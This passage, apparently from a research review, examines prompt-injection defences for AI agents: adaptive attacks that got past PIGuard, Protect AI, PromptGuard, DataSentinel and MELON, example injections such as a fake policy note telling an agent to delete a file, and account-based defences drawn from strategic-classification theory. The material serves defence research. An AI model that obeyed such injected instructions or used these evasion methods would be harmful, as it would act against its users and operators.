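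PIGuard resisted the search best, but the agent completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks with it, compared with 74% without a filter. Some of this resistance may come from flagging so much text, and Nasr and colleagues doubt that the resistance would last if an operator tuned the filter to a practical false positive rate. Protect AI's filter disrupted ordinary tasks just as much and gave less protection. PromptGuard caused almost no disruption but rarely stopped the fixed attack.

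The GPT-5 Mini results show that a fixed test can be misleading. The fixed attack never succeeded against that model, with or without a filter, so testing only that attack would have made the agent look safe. But the search succeeded in about half the cases or more, whichever filter was in place. Its success rates of 81% with Protect AI's filter and 75% with no filter are not directly comparable, because the researchers left out some cases in which Protect AI's filter had removed the data the attacker wanted after mistaking it for an attack.

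More than 500 people also attacked AI agents in an online contest with $20,000 in prizes. They could watch the agent's reasoning and tool use, but did not know that it might have defences. They produced 123 successful injections against filters in what the researchers call the strictest setting. The people and the search program both attempted 29 combinations of model and defence, including defences other than filters. For every combination, at least one person succeeded, while the program succeeded on 69% of them. However, this compares hundreds of people with a single run of a program. The best individual among those who tried all 29 succeeded on 75%.

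The contest is a poor guide to how much a filter helps. On five of the six models, a larger share of submissions succeeded with PromptGuard than without it (23.8% versus 9.3% on Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example). A filter that only blocks messages can't make a given message more likely to work. The task was the same in both versions, so some contestants may have reused messages that had already worked. Nasr and colleagues later published the study at USENIX Security 2026.

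### Why the filters missed these messages

Many of the messages that got through did not look like attacks. One that got past Protect AI's filter was a note about a company policy that required anyone rescheduling a meeting to delete a certain file as well. The deletion would look like part of the job to an agent rescheduling a meeting. Nasr and colleagues conclude that a filter that reads such a note out of context can't flag it without also flagging many more harmless messages. Such a note resembles ordinary work, which helps it both pass the filter and persuade the agent, so the attacker's two conditions conflict much less.

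Abdelnabi and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from an email challenge whose 839 participants knew which defences they faced. Some participants wrote emails that could have come from a colleague. One successful email was a friendly reminder to send an overdue confirmation, with a promise of pizza and beer. Text classifiers caught only 60% to 68% of the attacks. By contrast, a simple text classifier held the attack success rate to 8% on AgentDojo, where the attacks follow fixed templates.

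However, another result from the challenge suggests that the text contains more evidence than these classifiers use. A language model instructed to look for injections caught 99.4% of the attacks, and contestants needed five to six times as many attempts to beat it as to beat a text classifier. The researchers had adjusted the filters to flag fewer than 5% of harmless test messages, but even a rate somewhat below that could mean dozens of false positives a day in a busy shared inbox.

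Attackers can also use what they learn on one system against others. When Abdelnabi and colleagues replayed attacks from the challenge on models the contestants had never faced, the success rate was 58% against GPT-4o and 47% against GPT-5 mini. They also had GPT-5.4 sort the successful emails from the second phase into 12 general approaches, such as posing as someone in authority, and used these to generate 500 new messages. Of these, 90 worked against GPT-5.4-mini and 10 against GPT-5.2. Even a 2% success rate is useful to an attacker, who can cheaply generate thousands of messages and keep the ones that work.

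### What the sender's account could add

One piece of missing context is who sent the message. A note about deleting files after a calendar change is more plausible from the company's office manager than from a stranger. These experiments gave the filter no data about the sender's account, so they don't show how much such data would help.

As a rough illustration, suppose an assistant reads 10,000 emails with routine-looking requests, and 10 of them are injections that the text filter can't tell from the rest. People who have corresponded with the user sent 9,000 of the harmless emails and one injection. Strangers sent the other 990 harmless emails and nine injections. If the filter holds back every request from a stranger, it catches nine of the 10 injections. Its false positive rate is 9.9%, and 990 of the 999 emails it holds back are harmless.

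This would improve detection, but someone would have to check 999 emails to find nine injections. An attacker who knew the rule could also get around it by sending a harmless question and following up with the injection after getting a reply, or by hijacking the account of someone the user already knows.

### Filters that passed their designers' tests

Two other defences did much better against adaptive attacks, although their own designers ran the tests. *PIShield* (Zou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trains a simple classifier on a language model's internal activity as the model finishes reading a text. The classifier looks for signs that the text contains an instruction. On average, it missed 1.4% of ordinary attacks and flagged 0.5% of harmless texts.

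Zou and colleagues also tested PIShield against an attacker with full access to the models and the classifier. The attacker used a gradient method to optimize each injection both to make the model obey and to avoid detection. PIShield missed 2% of these injections on one test set and none on the other three. The researchers suggest that the two goals may conflict, because changes that make the model more likely to obey also make the instruction easier to detect.

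This result depends on how strong the attack was. Nasr and colleagues consider gradient attacks on language models unreliable and generally recommend methods that work directly on the text. The attack on PIShield also ran for 100 steps, while the original method used 500. The low false positive rate may not carry over to business email, because the harmless test texts came from sources such as quizzes and reading-comprehension exercises, which contain few requests. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that PIShield may flag legitimate instructions in the material it reads.

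Their comparison with other filters shows how much results depend on the test set. PIGuard, the most resistant of the four filters that Nasr and colleagues tested, missed 70% of the attacks in this comparison. PromptArmor, which asks a language model to look for injections, missed 46%, so not every filter of that type matches the 99.4% detection rate from the email challenge.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RedVisor*, added a small component that makes a language model write an analysis of the incoming text, pointing out any injections, before it answers the user. They tested two gradient attacks. The first, optimized to make the model obey, never succeeded. The second, optimized to make the analysis report no injection, succeeded in 4% to 7% of cases, depending on the model, compared with 3% or 4% for ordinary attacks. Liu and colleagues suggest that the changes that misled the analysis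 also garbled the injection. But neither attack was optimized for both goals, so the tests don't show whether an attacker could mislead the analysis and keep the injection intact.

An earlier detector, DataSentinel, is a reason for caution about both results. It prompts a language model to repeat a secret word and ignore the incoming text, then flags the text if the model doesn't repeat the word. Its designers, who include three of PIShield's six, trained it to withstand adaptive attacks and reported almost no misses, even against a gradient attack. Nasr and colleagues then trained a language model by trial and error to write better attack messages, and bypassed DataSentinel in every case. PIShield and RedVisor may be stronger, but surviving their own designers' gradient attacks doesn't establish that.

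### Combining filters of different kinds

If an attacker can tune a message to one filter, an operator might add a second that works differently. *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on this from a filter that monitors a small model, Qwen3-4B, at a late stage of processing, where changing the model's internal activity most affects whether it obeys an injection. It caught every injection disguised in any of five ways, such as replacing letters with similar-looking digits. The same kind of filter placed at the first stage caught only 13.3% of the injections disguised with digits.

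The researchers then optimized a string of characters to lower the late-stage filter's score while the model still followed the injected instructions. They tested the resulting messages on that filter and on a Protect AI text classifier, with both set to flag 5% of harmless messages.

| Filter | Ordinary injections caught | Optimized injections caught |
|---|---|---|
| Internal activity, late stage | 100% | 48% |
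| Text classifier | 62.5% | 60% |

So an attack on one filter doesn't necessarily work on a different kind. But the researchers optimized the string against only one filter, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if an attacker targeted both. The gradient method may also have been weak on this model. When the researchers used it separately to make injections more persuasive, the share the model obeyed fell from 28% to 10%.

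Wen and colleagues don't report how many of the optimized injections at least one filter caught. It could be anywhere from 60%, if the text classifier caught everything the other filter did, to 100%, if the two covered each other's misses. If their misses were independent, it would be

1 − 0.52 × 0.40 = 0.79

or 79%. The pair would therefore probably do better than either filter alone, but could also flag up to 10% of harmless messages.

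Nasr and colleagues report that their attacks still worked when they combined several defences. Their main results cover each defence separately, so they don't show how much longer a combination took to beat. Three of their four filters were also similar small classifiers, each trained on known attacks and harmless prompts. A message that resembles ordinary business could pass all three for the same reason, so the finding is weaker evidence about combinations of unlike filters.

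Results from the email challenge were more favourable. On some levels, an email had to get past every defence at once, including a text classifier, a language model used to detect injections, and a detector that monitored internal activity. Abdelnabi and colleagues found that stacking defences in this way significantly reduced the attack success rate. This is compatible with the other finding, because a combination of defences can stop most attempts and still fail against an attacker who keeps trying.

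The protection a second filter adds also depends on what the attacker can see. Suppose one draft in 10 passes filter A, one in 10 passes filter B, and the two are independent. An attacker who writes each draft from scratch needs about 100 drafts to find one that passes both. An attacker who can see both scores might find a draft that passes A after about 10 attempts, then spend another 10 adjusting it to pass B while still passing A. The second filter would then double the attacker's work instead of multiplying it by 10. An operator can make this harder by giving the same refusal whichever filter flagged the message, but that doesn't help if the attacker can run copies of both filters.

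A check on the sender's account differs even more from a text filter, because rewording the message does not affect it. But because of this, an attacker can also prepare the account and the message separately, refining the wording in private while the account ages.

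## When a known account rule still deters attackers, and what it costs newcomers

An attacker who prepares the account and the message separately can satisfy almost any account rule at some price, but a well-known rule can still deter attackers if meeting it costs more than the attack is likely to earn. Researchers call the study of such rules strategic classification.

### How attackers respond to a published rule

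*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) describes a game in which one player publishes a classifier and the other, who wants to be accepted, can change their features at a cost after seeing the rule. Acceptance is worth 1 to the second player and refusal −1, so they will change their features to gain acceptance only if the cost is less than the difference, 2.

The paper's example is a school that selects students partly by the number of books in their parents' home, because children from homes with many books tend to do better. Once parents know this, they can fill an attic with unread books. Books are cheap compared with a school place, so the number of books soon becomes a poor predictor of how well the child will do.

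A defender who expects attackers to buy aged accounts can set a stricter rule. Suppose accounts sell for $1 per month of age, and an account that passes the filter earns an attacker $5 on average. If the filter accepts accounts that are at least three months old, attackers can spend $3 to earn $5. If it requires six months, they would spend $6 to earn $5, so even attackers who know the exact threshold have no reason to buy.

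Honest users also have to meet the rule. A six-month requirement doesn't affect people who opened their accounts years ago, but someone who joined last week has to wait. A published rule therefore works best when it requires something that most honest users already have and attackers would have to buy.

Hardt and colleagues tested their approach on review spam from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. They estimated what spammers would lose by changing each feature. For example, removing a link to malware defeats the purpose of the message. A classifier that accounted for these losses outperformed a standard one, even when spammers did little gaming and the estimates were inaccurate.

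The best rule can be hard to find when there are many features. Hardt and colleagues give an efficient method for cases where each set of features has its own price and the attacker pays the difference between the price of the features they have and the price of those they want, but show that the general problem is intractable. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that, under a standard assumption about computing, even finding a rule that small changes can't improve is intractable in general. An operator choosing a single age threshold can avoid this problem by comparing the possible values.

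### When an attack pays

Suppose a suitable account costs $20, an attempt succeeds 5% of the time, and a success is worth $100 to the attacker. One attempt returns $5 on average, so buying an account for it loses $15. If the attacker can make five attempts before a ban, the account returns $25 and makes a profit of $5. In general, an attack pays if

attempts before a ban × chance of success × value of a success > price of the account

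At $1 per month of age, the operator can work out how old an account must be before buying one stops being profitable.

| Attempts before a ban | Average return | Age at which buying stops paying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $5 | 5 months |
| 2 | $10 | 10 months |
| 5 | $25 | 25 months |
| 10 | $50 | 50 months |

Fast banning can therefore matter as much as a high age threshold. An operator that bans attackers after one attempt needs to distrust only accounts less than five months old, while one that takes five attempts to notice them has to distrust all accounts less than two years old.

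A ban stops only the attempts an attacker hasn't made yet. Someone who posts 50 comments in a minute can make 50 attempts before the operator responds to the first. New accounts therefore need a limit on how much they can post before the operator has checked their earlier messages. In an indirect attack, a single comment can count as many attempts if many agents read it. If the account is on another platform, the filter's operator can stop trusting it but can't close it, so the attacker may still be able to use it against other operators.

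Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026), in *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, add checks and penalties to the theory. In their model, the price of faking a feature is

cost of the fake + chance of detection × loss if caught

In the paper's example, a loan applicant can earn a credential at a cost of 0.6 or falsify a report of their assets at a cost of 0.2. An applicant caught cheating loses a further 2. If the lender detects 5% of false reports, the expected cost of faking is 0.2 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.3, so the applicant cheats. If it detects 40% under the same scoring rule, the expected cost rises to 1.0, so the applicant earns the credential.

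An injection attacker has no honest way to reach the goal, so checks can only deter the attacker. The attacker may have little to lose, and Ebrahimi and Franceschetti show that an equal chance of detection for everyone first deters the people with the most to lose. A ban costs the attacker in the example a $20 account, while an honest developer banned by mistake might lose an account with ten years of work attached. More checking produces more of these mistakes, so in their model the best amount is just enough to make cheating unprofitable.

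An operator also has to consider every way of getting an account. If an aged account costs $20 to buy but only $10 to hijack, the attacker's cost is $10. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti find that checks on one route are worth more once the operator has covered the others, because a cheat who finds one route closed will use another. Their results are mathematical and assume that people know the chance of detection and the penalty in advance.

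### One very valuable target

This calculation no longer holds if one target is worth far more than the rest. Suppose an agent can publish new versions of a widely used program, and control of it is worth $1 million to an attacker. At a 5% chance of success, an attempt returns $50,000 on average. If accounts cost $1 per month of age, the operator would have to require accounts more than 4,000 years old to make the attempt unprofitable. Even if only one attempt in 10,000 succeeded, the average return would be $100, five times the price of the account.

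An operator that judges a rule by the average attacker can overlook the risk to the most valuable targets. Suppose 1,000 projects use the same filter, and a successful attack is worth $100 on 999 of them and $1 million on the last. A rule that makes attackers spend $20 per attempt would protect the 999 but leave the most valuable project exposed. The XZ Utils attacker spent more than two years preparing for such a target. Some attackers also act out of curiosity or revenge and may not mind losing money.

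### Keeping the rule secret

The case for keeping account rules secret is that it makes attackers waste effort. An attacker who doesn't know that a filter uses account age may buy followers instead of an older account. Attackers have to test the filter to find out, and each attempt risks a ban.

Hardt and colleagues call secrecy "not a robust solution", because information about a classifier can leak and outsiders can often learn about it from its decisions. They also accept that some classifiers may work well only if they stay secret.

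In one test of a text-based defence, secrecy stopped about a fifth of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. Nasr and colleagues attacked MELON, a prompt-injection defence with a hidden element, on Llama-3.3-70B. They succeeded 76% of the time without explicit knowledge of the defence and 95% with full knowledge. The same proportional reduction in the earlier calculation would lower the chance of success from 5% to 4%, so an attacker would need five attempts instead of four to recover the price of the account. This benefit is useful but small, and a hidden account rule might be easier or harder to work out than MELON was.

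Secrecy can also make a classifier less accurate. Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, study people who don't know the rule and estimate it from other people's features and results. They define the "price of opacity" as the classifier's error rate when people respond to their estimates, minus its error rate when people respond to the real rule. If this difference is positive, the classifier would be more accurate with its rule published.

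They tested this on 20,222 loan applications from the lending site Prosper, using a program to choose how applicants would change their features. The lender used Hardt and colleagues' method, which raises the standard for approval to account for applicants improving their features. Hiding the rule lowered accuracy by about 9 percentage points when each applicant had seen only a few examples, and by about 4 points when each had seen 4,096. With few examples, the lender wrongly refused roughly half of the qualified applicants it would have approved under a published rule. Some had changed the wrong features, and others had changed the right ones too little.

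The result may not fully apply to prompt injection. In Ghalme and colleagues' model, secrecy changes outcomes only by turning approvals into refusals, including for people who should be refused. They acknowledge that secrecy can therefore improve accuracy in some cases. An injection filter is meant to refuse attackers, and honest commenters rarely try to change their account's features. If the rule already accepts most honest accounts as they are, hiding it should do less harm than it did with the loans.

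Secrecy also affects people unequally. Ghalme and colleagues found that it can do the most harm to applicants with few social connections, who have fewer examples to learn from. Attackers who probe an injection filter and share what they learn may understand it best, while an honest newcomer whose message disappears does not know why.

Changing the hidden rule regularly might seem to solve the problem of leaks. Shao, Xie and Yang (2025), in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, study this situation, assuming that people respond to a weighted average of past rules. They find that hiding the current rule can multiply the operator's mistakes, in some cases by a factor of

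1 ÷ (1 − γ)

where γ, between 0 and 1, is larger when people give more weight to older rules. If γ is 0.9, the factor is 10. In other cases, the factor is the largest number of different profiles that people could disguise as the same one. These are worst-case results for operators that don't choose their rules at random, so typical losses could be much smaller.

An operator can publish the requirements that honest people can act on, such as confirming a phone number or asking a maintainer for approval. It can keep the signals it uses to link accounts secret, since knowing them mainly helps people who want to avoid detection. GitHub documents its integrity levels publicly, but a stranger who reads the documentation still can't approve their own comment.

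### Why communities distrust newcomers

Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, argue that when new identities are free, communities have to distrust all newcomers, because nobody can tell an honest stranger from a banned member with a new name. If a community treats newcomers the same as established members, a banned member can rejoin under a new name and lose nothing.

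The model is a repeated game in which players meet in random pairs and each chooses to cooperate or cheat. If both cooperate, each gets 1 point. If both cheat, each gets 0. If only one cheats, the cheat gets 2 and the other player loses 1. When players can't change their names, cooperation is easy to maintain because everyone can punish a player who cheated in the previous round. If they can change names freely, a player can cheat, collect 2 points and return as a newcomer.

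The solution is to make newcomers "pay their dues". Established players sometimes cheat newcomers, who cooperate anyway to earn good standing. A player who gives up an established name is treated as a newcomer again, so established players have a reason to behave. Friedman and Resnick found similar customs in practice. An eBay seller might wait for a new buyer's check to clear before sending the goods, but ship to an established buyer immediately. When strangers traded cards for the game Magic, the one without a reputation had to send theirs first.

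These dues also fall on honest newcomers. If a tenth of the players leave after each round and new ones replace them, the average score is about 5% lower than with full cooperation. Friedman and Resnick prove that no stable arrangement does much better in a large group where people occasionally make mistakes. For example, distrusting newcomers only after a round in which someone cheated would help little, because in a large group someone cheats in nearly every round.

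In the game, people want to stay and benefit from a good reputation. An injection attacker may want only one success, and will accept the dues if the attack is worth more to them. An honest newcomer whose first message disappears may leave, which would make the loss larger than in the game.

### The cost of blocking new accounts

Suppose a project receives 2,000 messages from new accounts, of which 8 are attacks. Blocking all 2,000 stops the 8 attacks but loses 1,992 honest messages, or 249 per attack. This is worthwhile only if the harm from an average attack exceeds the benefit of 249 honest messages. If only 5% of the attacks would have succeeded, the harm from an average successful attack would have to exceed the benefit of 4,980 honest messages.

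Blocking new accounts looks even worse if the project already has a text filter. Suppose the filter catches 6 of the 8 attacks and wrongly flags 2% of the honest messages, or about 40. Blocking all new accounts as well would stop only two more attacks and lose another 1,952 honest messages, or 976 for each additional attack stopped. But the two attacks the filter misses may be the best written and most dangerous.

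The total loss could grow over time, because some of the people who wrote those messages might have become regular contributors. Even asking people to open an account may put some off, including people who would have reported one serious bug and never returned. Community Data Science Collective's *The Hidden Costs of Requiring Accounts* gives the usual reasons for thinking that this does little harm, which are that people without accounts are a common source of vandalism, opening an account is quick, and the most valuable contributors usually have one already. Those reasons don't take one-time bug reporters into account.

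### Alternatives to blocking

The table compares ways of handling the same 2,000 messages. The review time assumes two minutes per message.

| Response to new accounts | Honest messages that reach the agent | Effect on the 8 attacks | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block all | None | None reach the agent | 1,992 lost messages |
| Review by a person | Those the reviewer approves, after a delay | The reviewer has to notice them | About 67 hours of work |
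| Reduced permissions | All | All reach the agent, but success is worth less | The agent can do less for newcomers |
| Refundable deposit | Those from people willing to pay | Cheap attacks stop paying | Some people can't or won't pay |
| Vouching | Those from people with a sponsor | The attacker has to win or fake a sponsor | Newcomers need to find a sponsor |

Review is more practical if people read only the messages that the text filter flags as somewhat suspicious. If it flags a tenth of the total, people can read those 200 messages in less than seven hours. The other 1,800 go straight to the agent, including any attacks among them.

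Reduced permissions lower the value of an attack instead of raising its price. For example, an agent could summarize a newcomer's bug report without being able to send email or open private projects. If this reduced the value of a success from $100 to $10, each attempt would return an average of 50 cents at a 5% success rate, and an attacker would need 40 attempts to recover the price of a $20 account. Reduced permissions can also protect the million-dollar target, which no realistic age requirement can do. But an injection could still distort the summary, and a person or another agent with more permissions might act on the distorted version.

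A newcomer pays a deposit, which the operator returns later or keeps after a ban. In the earlier example, five attempts earned $25 from a $20 account. A $10 deposit would raise the attacker's cost to $30, so the attack would lose money. Honest users would get their deposits back unless the operator banned them by mistake. If all 40 false positives in the previous example led to bans, those users would lose $400 in total.

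An operator that keeps the deposits would profit from its own mistakes. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti's related conclusion about penalties in general is that someone who considered everybody's welfare would prefer frequent checks with mild penalties, while a firm that doesn't bear the harm of false accusations would prefer few checks with severe penalties.

Friedman and Resnick see two problems with charging for entry. A deposit needs a central authority to decide who has misbehaved. An entry fee avoids this, because the operator never returns it, but people differ in how much they can afford. If money matters 100 times less to rich users than to poor ones, a fee high enough to deter rich cheats will shut out poor honest users. Even a refundable deposit would have a similar effect if it were large enough to deter a rich attacker.

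Some software projects have started to use vouching. Willison (2026), in *7th February 2026*, describes Vouch, a system the developer Mitchell Hashimoto made for projects receiving large numbers of worthless AI-generated pull requests. People can't contribute until an existing contributor vouches for them, and contributors can also block someone by denouncing them. Each project decides who qualifies and how.

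A project can choose which activities need a sponsor, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Vouch*, so it could leave bug reports open to everyone and restrict only code. Projects can also combine their lists, as It's FOSS's *Mitchell Hashimoto Launches 'Vouch' to Fight AI Slop in Open Source Ecosystem* reports. A newcomer to one project may then already have a sponsor from another, but one bad decision can also give an attacker access to several projects. If a project lets new members vouch for others, one attacker who gets in can admit more accounts, which is the weakness Douceur identified. The project could limit this by rechecking everyone a denounced member had sponsored.

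Friedman and Resnick also propose a "once-in-a-lifetime" identifier. A trusted organization checks each person's real identity and gives them one permanent pseudonym for each community. Encryption prevents the organization from seeing which pseudonym belongs to whom. Since a banned person can't get a second pseudonym, the community can immediately trust newcomers who have one. It can still admit people without one but treat them with more suspicion. This would make bans last, but it wouldn't prevent a first attack, and a banned attacker might be able to buy or borrow someone else's pseudonym to attack again.

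## Training a classifier on what each feature costs to fake

An operator that knows roughly what each feature costs to fake can train the classifier to rely less on features that attackers can change cheaply. Yizheng Chen led two papers on this. (The study of repeated image queries was by a different Chen.) The first paper changes how decision trees learn, and the second proves limits on how far an attacker can move the score. Both use Twitter spam as a test case.

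### Why equal-sized changes are a poor model

Research on robust classifiers has focused on images, as *Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning* (2025) points out. Researchers often assume that an attacker can change each input feature by up to the same amount, in either direction. This is reasonable for pixels, because no pixel is much harder to change than another.

Training against an attacker who can change every scaled feature by the same amount works badly for accounts. Suppose a classifier scales account age so that 1 means ten years, and links per post so that 1 means ten links. An attacker who can change each feature by 0.1 can then add a year of age or remove one link. But a real attacker can delete every link in seconds, and has to wait a year or buy an older account to add the age. A classifier trained against the assumed attacker will rely too little on age and too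 much on links.

The cost of changing a feature also depends on the direction of the change. *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2019) gives the example that removing a digital signature from a malicious program is easier than adding one from Microsoft. Besides money, the paper's costs include stopping the attack from working and drawing attention to the attacker.

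How hard a feature is to fake also depends on the account the attacker starts with. Someone who hijacks a maintainer's account takes over an honest person's history and may not need to change any account features.

### How a tree learns to expect cheating

A decision tree uses yes-or-no questions to sort cases, such as whether an account is less than six months old. An ordinary training program tries many such questions and keeps the one that best separates malicious cases from harmless ones.

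Chen and colleagues have an expert first estimate how far an attacker can afford to lower each feature, *l*, and how far the attacker can afford to raise it, *h*. A case with the value *x* could then turn up anywhere from

*x* − *l* to *x* + *h*

For example, suppose four attackers have accounts that are 1, 2, 4 and 5 months old, and four honest users have accounts that are 7, 9, 15 and 20 months old. An attacker can raise an account's age by up to six months, and nobody gains by making an account younger. The classifier treats accounts younger than the split as malicious.

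| Split at | Correct without cheating, of 8 | Correct in the worst case, of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 8 | 4 |
| 8 months | 7 | 4 |
| 12 months | 6 | 6 |
| 17.5 months | 5 | 5 |

Ordinary training would set the threshold at six months, which separates the two groups perfectly, but all four attackers can get past it. None of them can get past a 12-month threshold, because the oldest attacker's account reaches only 11 months. The robust method therefore sets the threshold at 12 months, which misclassifies the two honest users whose accounts are seven and nine months old.

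In real data, many cases may be close enough to a split to cross it. With 20 such cases, there are more than a million ways to divide them between the two sides. The program therefore goes through the cases one at a time, putting each on whichever side makes the split worse. This may miss the worst combination, but it is fast enough to repeat for every possible split. The program then keeps the split that does best after the cases have been placed this way.

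### The test on spam links

Chen and colleagues tested the method on 422,672 tweets containing links, of which 186,526 were spam. They rated the cost of raising and the cost of lowering each of the 25 features as negligible, low, medium or high. In the model they highlight, an attacker could change a feature by 12% of its full range if the cost was negligible, 6% if it was low, 3% if it was medium, and not at all if it was high.

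They then simulated an attacker who could see the whole classifier and used a solver to find the lowest-cost change that would evade it. Changing a low-cost feature counted twice as much as changing a negligible-cost one by the same amount, and changing a medium-cost feature counted four times as much. Evading the highlighted model cost 10.6 times as much as evading an ordinary one.

Several other models offered a better trade-off. The table compares all the models using the same costs for faking each feature. The last column shows how much spam each model caught at a 1% false positive rate.

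| Training | Evasion cost, compared with ordinary training | Accuracy | False positive rate | Spam caught at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 99.4% | 0.9% | 99.7% |
| Costs, narrower ranges (8%, 4%, 2%, 0%) | 9.9 | 98.2% | 2.1% | 96.1% |
| Costs, highlighted model (12%, 6%, 3%, 0%) | 10.6 | 96.5% | 4.1% | 79.5% |
| Costs, widest ranges (32%, 16%, 8%, 0%) | 3.4 | 93.9% | 9.6% | 69.1% |
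| Equal ranges of 3% | 8.0 | 96.6% | 5.5% | 81.8% |
| Equal ranges of 10% | 15.6 | 91.9% | 12.0% | 69.3% |

The model with narrower ranges gave almost the same protection as the highlighted model, with half as many false positives. At a 1% false positive rate, the highlighted model missed about 20% of the spam, while the narrower one missed about 4%. Preparing for a richer attacker didn't always help. The model with the widest ranges was easier to evade and less accurate than the highlighted one.

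Equal ranges of 10% produced the highest evasion cost, even when that cost was calculated with different prices for different features. But they also produced a false positive rate of 12%, which an operator almost certainly wouldn't accept. Unequal ranges don't always make evasion harder, but they can do so at a false positive rate an operator might accept.

The figure of 10.6 comes from the researchers' ratings of difficulty, so it doesn't mean that an attack costing $10 would now cost $106. With their three other price lists, the highlighted model was about seven to nine times as hard to evade as the ordinary one. The similar results are reassuring, though all four lists rank the features in much the same way. The ordinary model had 30 trees, while the robust ones had 150 deeper trees, so some of the differences may come from model size.

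The test is only indirect evidence about account features, because just four of the 25 features describe the user's account or posts: the numbers of mentions, hashtags and tweets, and the share of posts with links. The other 21 describe the servers and redirections behind the link. None of the 25 is account age.

### Rules that hold for every possible input

Cost-aware trees make evasion harder on average, but they don't guarantee anything about a particular account. *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2021) trains classifiers that provably obey chosen rules for every possible input. This guarantee is stronger than checking that a classifier resists small changes to the cases in a test set, because attackers can send cases unlike any in the test set.

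In the formulas below, *F*(*x*) is the score of a case *x*, and the classifier flags the case if the score is 0 or more. The case *x′* is a changed version of *x*.

Monotonicity means that raising a feature can move the score in only one direction. For a feature that should increase suspicion, such as the number of accounts a user follows, the rule is

*F*(*x*) ≤ *F*(*x′*) if *x′* has a higher value of that feature and is otherwise the same as *x*

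For a feature that should reduce suspicion, the inequality is reversed.

Stability limits how much any change to one feature can matter:

|*F*(*x*) − *F*(*x′*)| ≤ *c* if *x* and *x′* differ only in that feature

The number *c* is the stability bound. The rule covers changes of any size because an attacker can often set an easily faked feature to any value.

The high-confidence rule protects the classifier's surest decisions. Let *g* convert a score to a probability between 0 and 1, and let *δ* be a high probability such as 0.98. Then

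*F*(*x′*) ≥ 0 if *g*(*F*(*x*)) ≥ *δ* and *x′* differs from *x* only in cheap features

If the classifier is at least 98% sure that a case is malicious, an attacker can't get it through by changing features that are easy to fake. These features can still decide less certain cases.

The last two rules are redundancy and small neighbourhood. Redundancy divides the features that are cheap to fake into groups and requires an attacker to change features in more than one group to reverse a confident decision. Small neighbourhood limits how much the score can change when an attacker changes every feature slightly.

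### Training, finding a counterexample and repairing

Chen and colleagues build the classifier from rules of the form "if these conditions hold, add this number to the score". They add one tree at a time, convert it to such rules, and repair the classifier before adding the next tree.

In one of their examples, changing the share of an account's posts that contain links must not move the score by more than 1. A checking program searches all possible accounts for a pair that breaks this limit. It finds an account with 2,000 followers whose score changes by 1.31 when the share drops from 0.9 to 0.223.

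The training program then fits the classifier to the data as well as it can while keeping this pair's scores within 1 of each other. The repair also covers every other pair that triggers the same rules. The checking program searches again and, in this example, finds another violation, so the cycle repeats. Later rounds keep all earlier repairs.

The process ends when the checking program proves that no violation exists. It fails if the required repairs contradict one another, but Chen and colleagues successfully trained all 15 classifiers they report.

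### Which account features count as cheap

The researchers applied the method to 40,000 Twitter accounts, each described by 15 features. They counted a feature as easy to fake if changing it took no significant time, effort or money.

| Cheap to change | Not counted as cheap |
|---|---|
| Length of username, from five characters up | Account age |
| Length of profile description | Number of followers |
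| Number of tweets | Number of accounts followed |
| Tweets per day | Ratio of accounts followed to followers |
| Share of tweets with links | Variation in the number of accounts followed |
| Share of tweets with unique links | Average daily change in the number of accounts followed |
| Share of tweets mentioning other users | Similarity between the account's tweets |
| Share of tweets with unique mentions | |

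The researchers based some of these choices on prices from an underground forum, where they analysed 6,125 posts offering Twitter accounts for sale. Accounts with usernames of up to four characters cost an average of $1,598, compared with $298 for those listed with longer names. Only names of at least five characters therefore count as cheap. Accounts with more followers also cost more.

The researchers didn't report how an account's age affects its price. They required the classifier to treat older accounts as less suspicious because spammers keep opening new accounts to escape blocklists. That explains why age is useful evidence, but it doesn't show whether age is expensive to fake.

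Account age wasn't on the list of features that are cheap to fake, so the stability, high-confidence and redundancy rules didn't apply to it. The monotonicity rule prevented greater age from raising the suspicion score but didn't limit how far it could lower the score. The small-neighbourhood rule covered only changes in age of up to a tenth of its standard deviation. An attacker could therefore still lower the score substantially by buying an old account.

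### What the guarantees cost

A classifier that obeyed all five rules caught 81.6% of spam accounts, compared with 87.0% for an ordinary one. Its false positive rate was only 0.1 percentage points higher, but it missed about 40% more spam accounts (184 out of every 1,000, compared with 130).

| Classifier | Spam accounts caught | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.0% | 2.3% |
| Monotonicity only, standard software | 86.7% | 2.7% |
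| Stability only, bound of 8 | 86.0% | 2.1% |
| Stability only, bound of 4 | 83.5% | 3.1% |
| Stability only, bound of 2 | 83.3% | 2.9% |
| All five rules | 81.6% | 2.4% |

Enforcing monotonicity alone takes little compute and doesn't require the new method, because XGBoost, a widely used program for training decision trees, already offers it. The full method took a median of 29 hours to train on this dataset, compared with about a minute for an ordinary classifier. That could work for an operator who retrains every month, but it is too slow for responding to a new attack the same day.

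Limiting easily faked features can also work better than discarding them. On the spam-link data, a classifier trained without them had an AUC of 0.961. One that used them under the high-confidence rule reached 0.986, but its false positive rate was 5.4%, compared with 1.5% for ordinary training.

The bounds in the five-rule classifier were loose. With the usual conversion from scores to probabilities, 98% confidence corresponds to a score of about 3.9, so a stability bound of 8 would allow one cheap change to turn a 98% confident spam verdict into a clear pass. The high-confidence rule prevents this, but only for one cheap feature at a time. The redundancy rule extends the protection to both features in a group, such as total tweets and tweets per day. If a spammer shortens the profile description and also posts fewer links, the changes affect two groups, and none of the rules guarantees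 that the classifier will still flag an account it was confident about.

The rules hold for accounts the classifier has never seen, but the accuracy figures may not. The researchers split the accounts at random, and the data come from a study published in 2011. Later spammers, or attackers who don't send spam, could be much harder to catch.

### Capping what an account can contribute

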